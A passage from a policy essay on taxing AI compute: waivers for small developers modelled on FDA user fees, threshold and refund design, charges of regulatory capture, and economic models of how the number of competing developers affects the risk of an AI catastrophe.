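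A tax on research compute would have less of this effect, because a small project would owe a small tax. The fixed costs would come from the rules around the tax, such as audits, safety cases and record-keeping, and would increase if each state had different rules. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, California gives them 15 days, and Illinois will also require independent audits.

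### Waivers for small drug companies

American drug regulators worried about small companies as early as the 1950s. According to an FDA history, Commissioner Charles Crawford thought that fees would discourage companies, especially small ones, from applying to sell new drugs. Congress later introduced review fees, and they have become a serious expense. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in the 2027 fiscal year. That is nearly half the cash of a company with $10 million in the bank, but less than 0.05% of the annual sales of a company that sells $10 billion of medicines.

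A company with fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market can submit its first application free but pays for later ones, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. Companies can also seek a waiver on other grounds, such as that the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation, but the law firm AGG says in *Money for Nothin'* that clients ask for the small-business waiver most often. Makers of generic drugs had no such waiver, and small ones complained that the fees were too expensive, especially while they waited for approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic User Fees Need Small Business Waiver, Firms Say; Congress May Agree*.

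These waivers show that legislators took the problem seriously, but not how many companies the fee would otherwise have kept out. Their most useful feature for AI is that they exempt a small drug company only from the fee. The company still has to show that its drug is safe and effective. A small AI developer could likewise be exempt from a compute charge but still have to test a model with dangerous capabilities.

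Medical devices have a reduced rate instead. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives $636,732 as the full fee for an application and $159,183 as the fee for a small business. To qualify, a company and its affiliates must have no more than $100 million in combined annual sales, as The FDA Group explains. If affiliates' sales didn't count, a large manufacturer could set up a small subsidiary for each device and pay a quarter of the fee.

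### Thresholds, rising rates and refunds

Under New York's RAISE Act, crossing the $500 million revenue threshold can cost a developer more than the added revenue. In the example with a $4 million share, a developer that raised its revenue from $499 million to $501 million would gain $2 million, owe $4 million and take on new duties, so it might delay a contract until January. Calero's proposed tax avoids this jump in cost because a developer that crosses the threshold pays only on the compute above it.

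Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it all on frontier research and stay below New York's revenue threshold because it sold nothing. A compute threshold would cover that laboratory, but as chips got cheaper it would also cover smaller and smaller companies unless officials raised it.

New York's fines also favour the richest developers, because they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just over the threshold, but only about 0.02% of the $17 billion that Anthropic took in during a single quarter. Chip Dispatch questions whether penalties of this size will change how the largest companies behave. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, like the GDPR's, would burden companies more evenly.

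Under a rising rate, large developers can pay less by splitting up. Under the earlier schedule of 10 and 30 cents, a developer that uses 10 billion chip-hours pays $2.8 billion, while ten companies using 1 billion each would pay $1 billion in total. American drug and device law treats companies as affiliates when one has the power to control the other or a third party has the power to control both. The same test would cover ordinary subsidiaries here. It might miss a formally independent laboratory that relied on one large developer for its chips and licensed all its discoveries to that developer.

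A simpler option is to give every developer a $20 million credit against a charge of 20 cents per chip-hour. The small developer in the table would then owe nothing, and the large one would owe $1.98 billion instead of $2 billion. The large developer would still pay 20 cents for each extra chip-hour, so the charge would restrain it as much as before. Officials would again have to stop the large developer from claiming one credit per subsidiary.

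Refunds can easily favour large developers over small ones. Suppose the government collected 20 cents per chip-hour from both developers and returned the money in proportion to the tokens they sold, much as Sweden returns its nitrogen oxide charge. If the large developer sold 99.5% of the tokens, it would receive about $10 million more than it had paid. The small developer would lose the same amount because it did more research for each token it sold.

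Discounts for passing a safety audit also favour large developers, because an audit has a fixed cost. If an audit costs $5 million and halves the charge, the large developer would save $1 billion and the small one $10 million. A company one-tenth the size of the small one would save only $1 million, so it would skip the audit. The government could pay for small companies' audits with revenue from the charge.

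Remedies that exempt small developers let followers catch up with the leaders, just as a charge in one country helps untaxed foreign rivals. Whether this is bad for safety depends on what the developers do once the followers have caught up.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November 2026 plan for pacing AI development "regulatory capture". Capture means that an industry, or its strongest members, steers regulation to its own benefit. The suspicion is understandable because the plan came from the head of a company that Karpf had already described as winning the race.

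Amodei says he wants to give safety work time to catch up, and he wants the limits in law because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. The limits would apply to Anthropic too. But a rule that delayed every developer equally would also keep them in the same order, which would benefit the leading company most.

A developer could support such a rule for both reasons. In Gan's model, a common rule makes each developer wait more than four years longer for its profits but greatly raises the chance that it survives to collect them. After discounting for the wait, his figures imply that each developer's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the rule. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the payoff is about a fifth higher. A purely selfish company would therefore support the rule even if it had no rivals weak enough to exclude.

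In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist there, similarly says that companies may call for regulation for reasons other than public-minded restraint, since common rules also relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This explains why a company might warn about AI while spending billions on it. Regulatory capture is still possible, because a company that wants common rules can lobby for the version that hurts its rivals most.

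The details of a proposal are better evidence of regulatory capture than a company's support for it. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would prefer large fixed requirements, no exemptions for small developers and modest fines. It would have little reason to support a tax whose rate rose with compute, or a cap that applied only to the leading developers. If Anthropic campaigned for a charge that cost it more than it cost its competitors, that would be a costly signal of the kind Spence described. A waiting period before new models can help build the next ones is harder to classify. The developer with the best new model would lose the most from it, but it would also stop that developer's rivals from using AI to catch up.

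Some experts worry more about capture in the other direction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, quotes one who thinks that racing leads large AI providers to lobby for deregulation, or to set standards that everyone else must follow. Another wants developers to form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, which would set and enforce minimum standards. Such a company could restrain its members without waiting for Congress, but it could also keep a new competitor out by refusing to insure it.

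American competition law already deals with part of this problem. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that calls for weighing the benefits of certain joint ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition. He would distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he acknowledges that this distinction does not prove an antitrust exemption harmless. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

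### Would fewer developers be safer?

Economists usually count it as a cost if a charge drives companies out. In a race with a shared danger, it may also be a benefit. Gan's model gives a threshold for when a developer accepts another month of delay. The delay has to reduce the danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ measures how much finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of what all the developers stand to gain. The threshold rises with the number of developers because each one takes into account a smaller share of the harm it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from.

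| Developers | Danger a month's delay must remove | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With a single developer, the formula gives 0.25%, the same as a common rule, because that developer has no rivals to beat and bears all the harm itself.

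These figures assume that, at a given research share, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many companies it has. Gan also tries a version in which each extra developer adds its own danger. In that version, developers do not always race harder as their number grows, because the prize matters less to each of them. But the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one developer to five.

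A promise of restraint from one developer is also worth more when there are fewer developers. In Gan's model, when one of N developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times the rest of what each developer stands to gain. Below that level, they speed up. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the rest, and with four, more than eight times.

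*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking, even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Suppose the other firms' race already costs a company $10 billion in expected losses. Joining would add $1 billion to those losses but give the company a chance of winning that is worth $3 billion. The company joins because it would then expect to lose $8 billion instead of $10 billion.

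In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the cutoff they also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it they make it more dangerous. A compute charge that shrank every firm's resources could therefore help in a crowded race but do harm in one with few competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain may work better than taxing them all.

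### A small lead can be worse than none

A charge will rarely drive out all but one developer, and will more often change how far ahead the leader is. Jensen and colleagues model this with developers that pay different prices for compute. If one developer pays little enough, the chance of disaster falls towards zero, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can afford to spend compute on safety.

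Under the formula for winning, a lead must be large before it eases competitive pressure much. When two developers are level, 1% more performance adds 0.25 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. The gain is still 0.24 points for a developer with a 60% chance, but only 0.09 points for one with a 90% chance. A modest discount on compute can therefore make a disaster more likely, because the favoured developer expands while competitive pressure barely falls.

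Exempting small developers from a charge instead narrows the lead by giving them cheaper compute. Jensen and colleagues find that closing the gap encourages developers to cut corners on safety if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. If safety gets easier with capability, or only slightly harder, helping the weaker developer can be better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence that position in the race affects behaviour, though this evidence comes from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game in which the players risked only their own losses.

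Favouring the most careful developer doesn't reliably reduce the risk of disaster either. If one developer is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, giving it cheaper compute often makes a disaster more likely, because the rival takes more risks to keep up. Cheaper compute for the more careful developer reduces the risk more reliably when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and when only the winner can cause a disaster.

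### What a dominant developer could do

These models make concentration look safer partly because of what they leave out. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a dominant developer uses its advantage to improve safety because a disaster would hurt it and because the prize for winning is fixed. The researchers acknowledge that the result would not strictly hold if the developer also wanted better performance for its own sake or wanted it sooner. A dominant developer that thought the danger was small would also have little reason to spend much on safety, and no competitor could offer its customers something safer.

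None of the models includes the harm a company could do on purpose. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho warns that, without the right measures, AI could produce far greater inequality than people have ever experienced. He considers competition policy critical to preventing this, along with changes to political institutions. Keep The Future Human, an essay on the risks of AGI, says that a few huge private companies are already racing to build it with little outside oversight. A charge that left only one or two of them in the race might make it less intense, but a government that depended on those companies for its defence and public services would find it hard to order them to stop.

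A flat fee would be an especially poor way to decide which developers remain, because it favours those with the most money, whether or not they are careful. If officials wanted fewer developers, they could grant licences based on safety records and impose duties in return. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest publicly funding a cautious developer as another option, which could encourage private companies to slow down even though it would add a competitor.

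Governments may be able to prevent a dangerous race without creating a monopoly. In Gan's model, three developers bound by a common rule face the same chance of catastrophe as a single developer would. Three developers are harder to supervise than one, and each would gain by secretly breaking the rule. But customers could switch between them, employees who objected to one developer's conduct could work for another, and auditors could compare each developer with the others.
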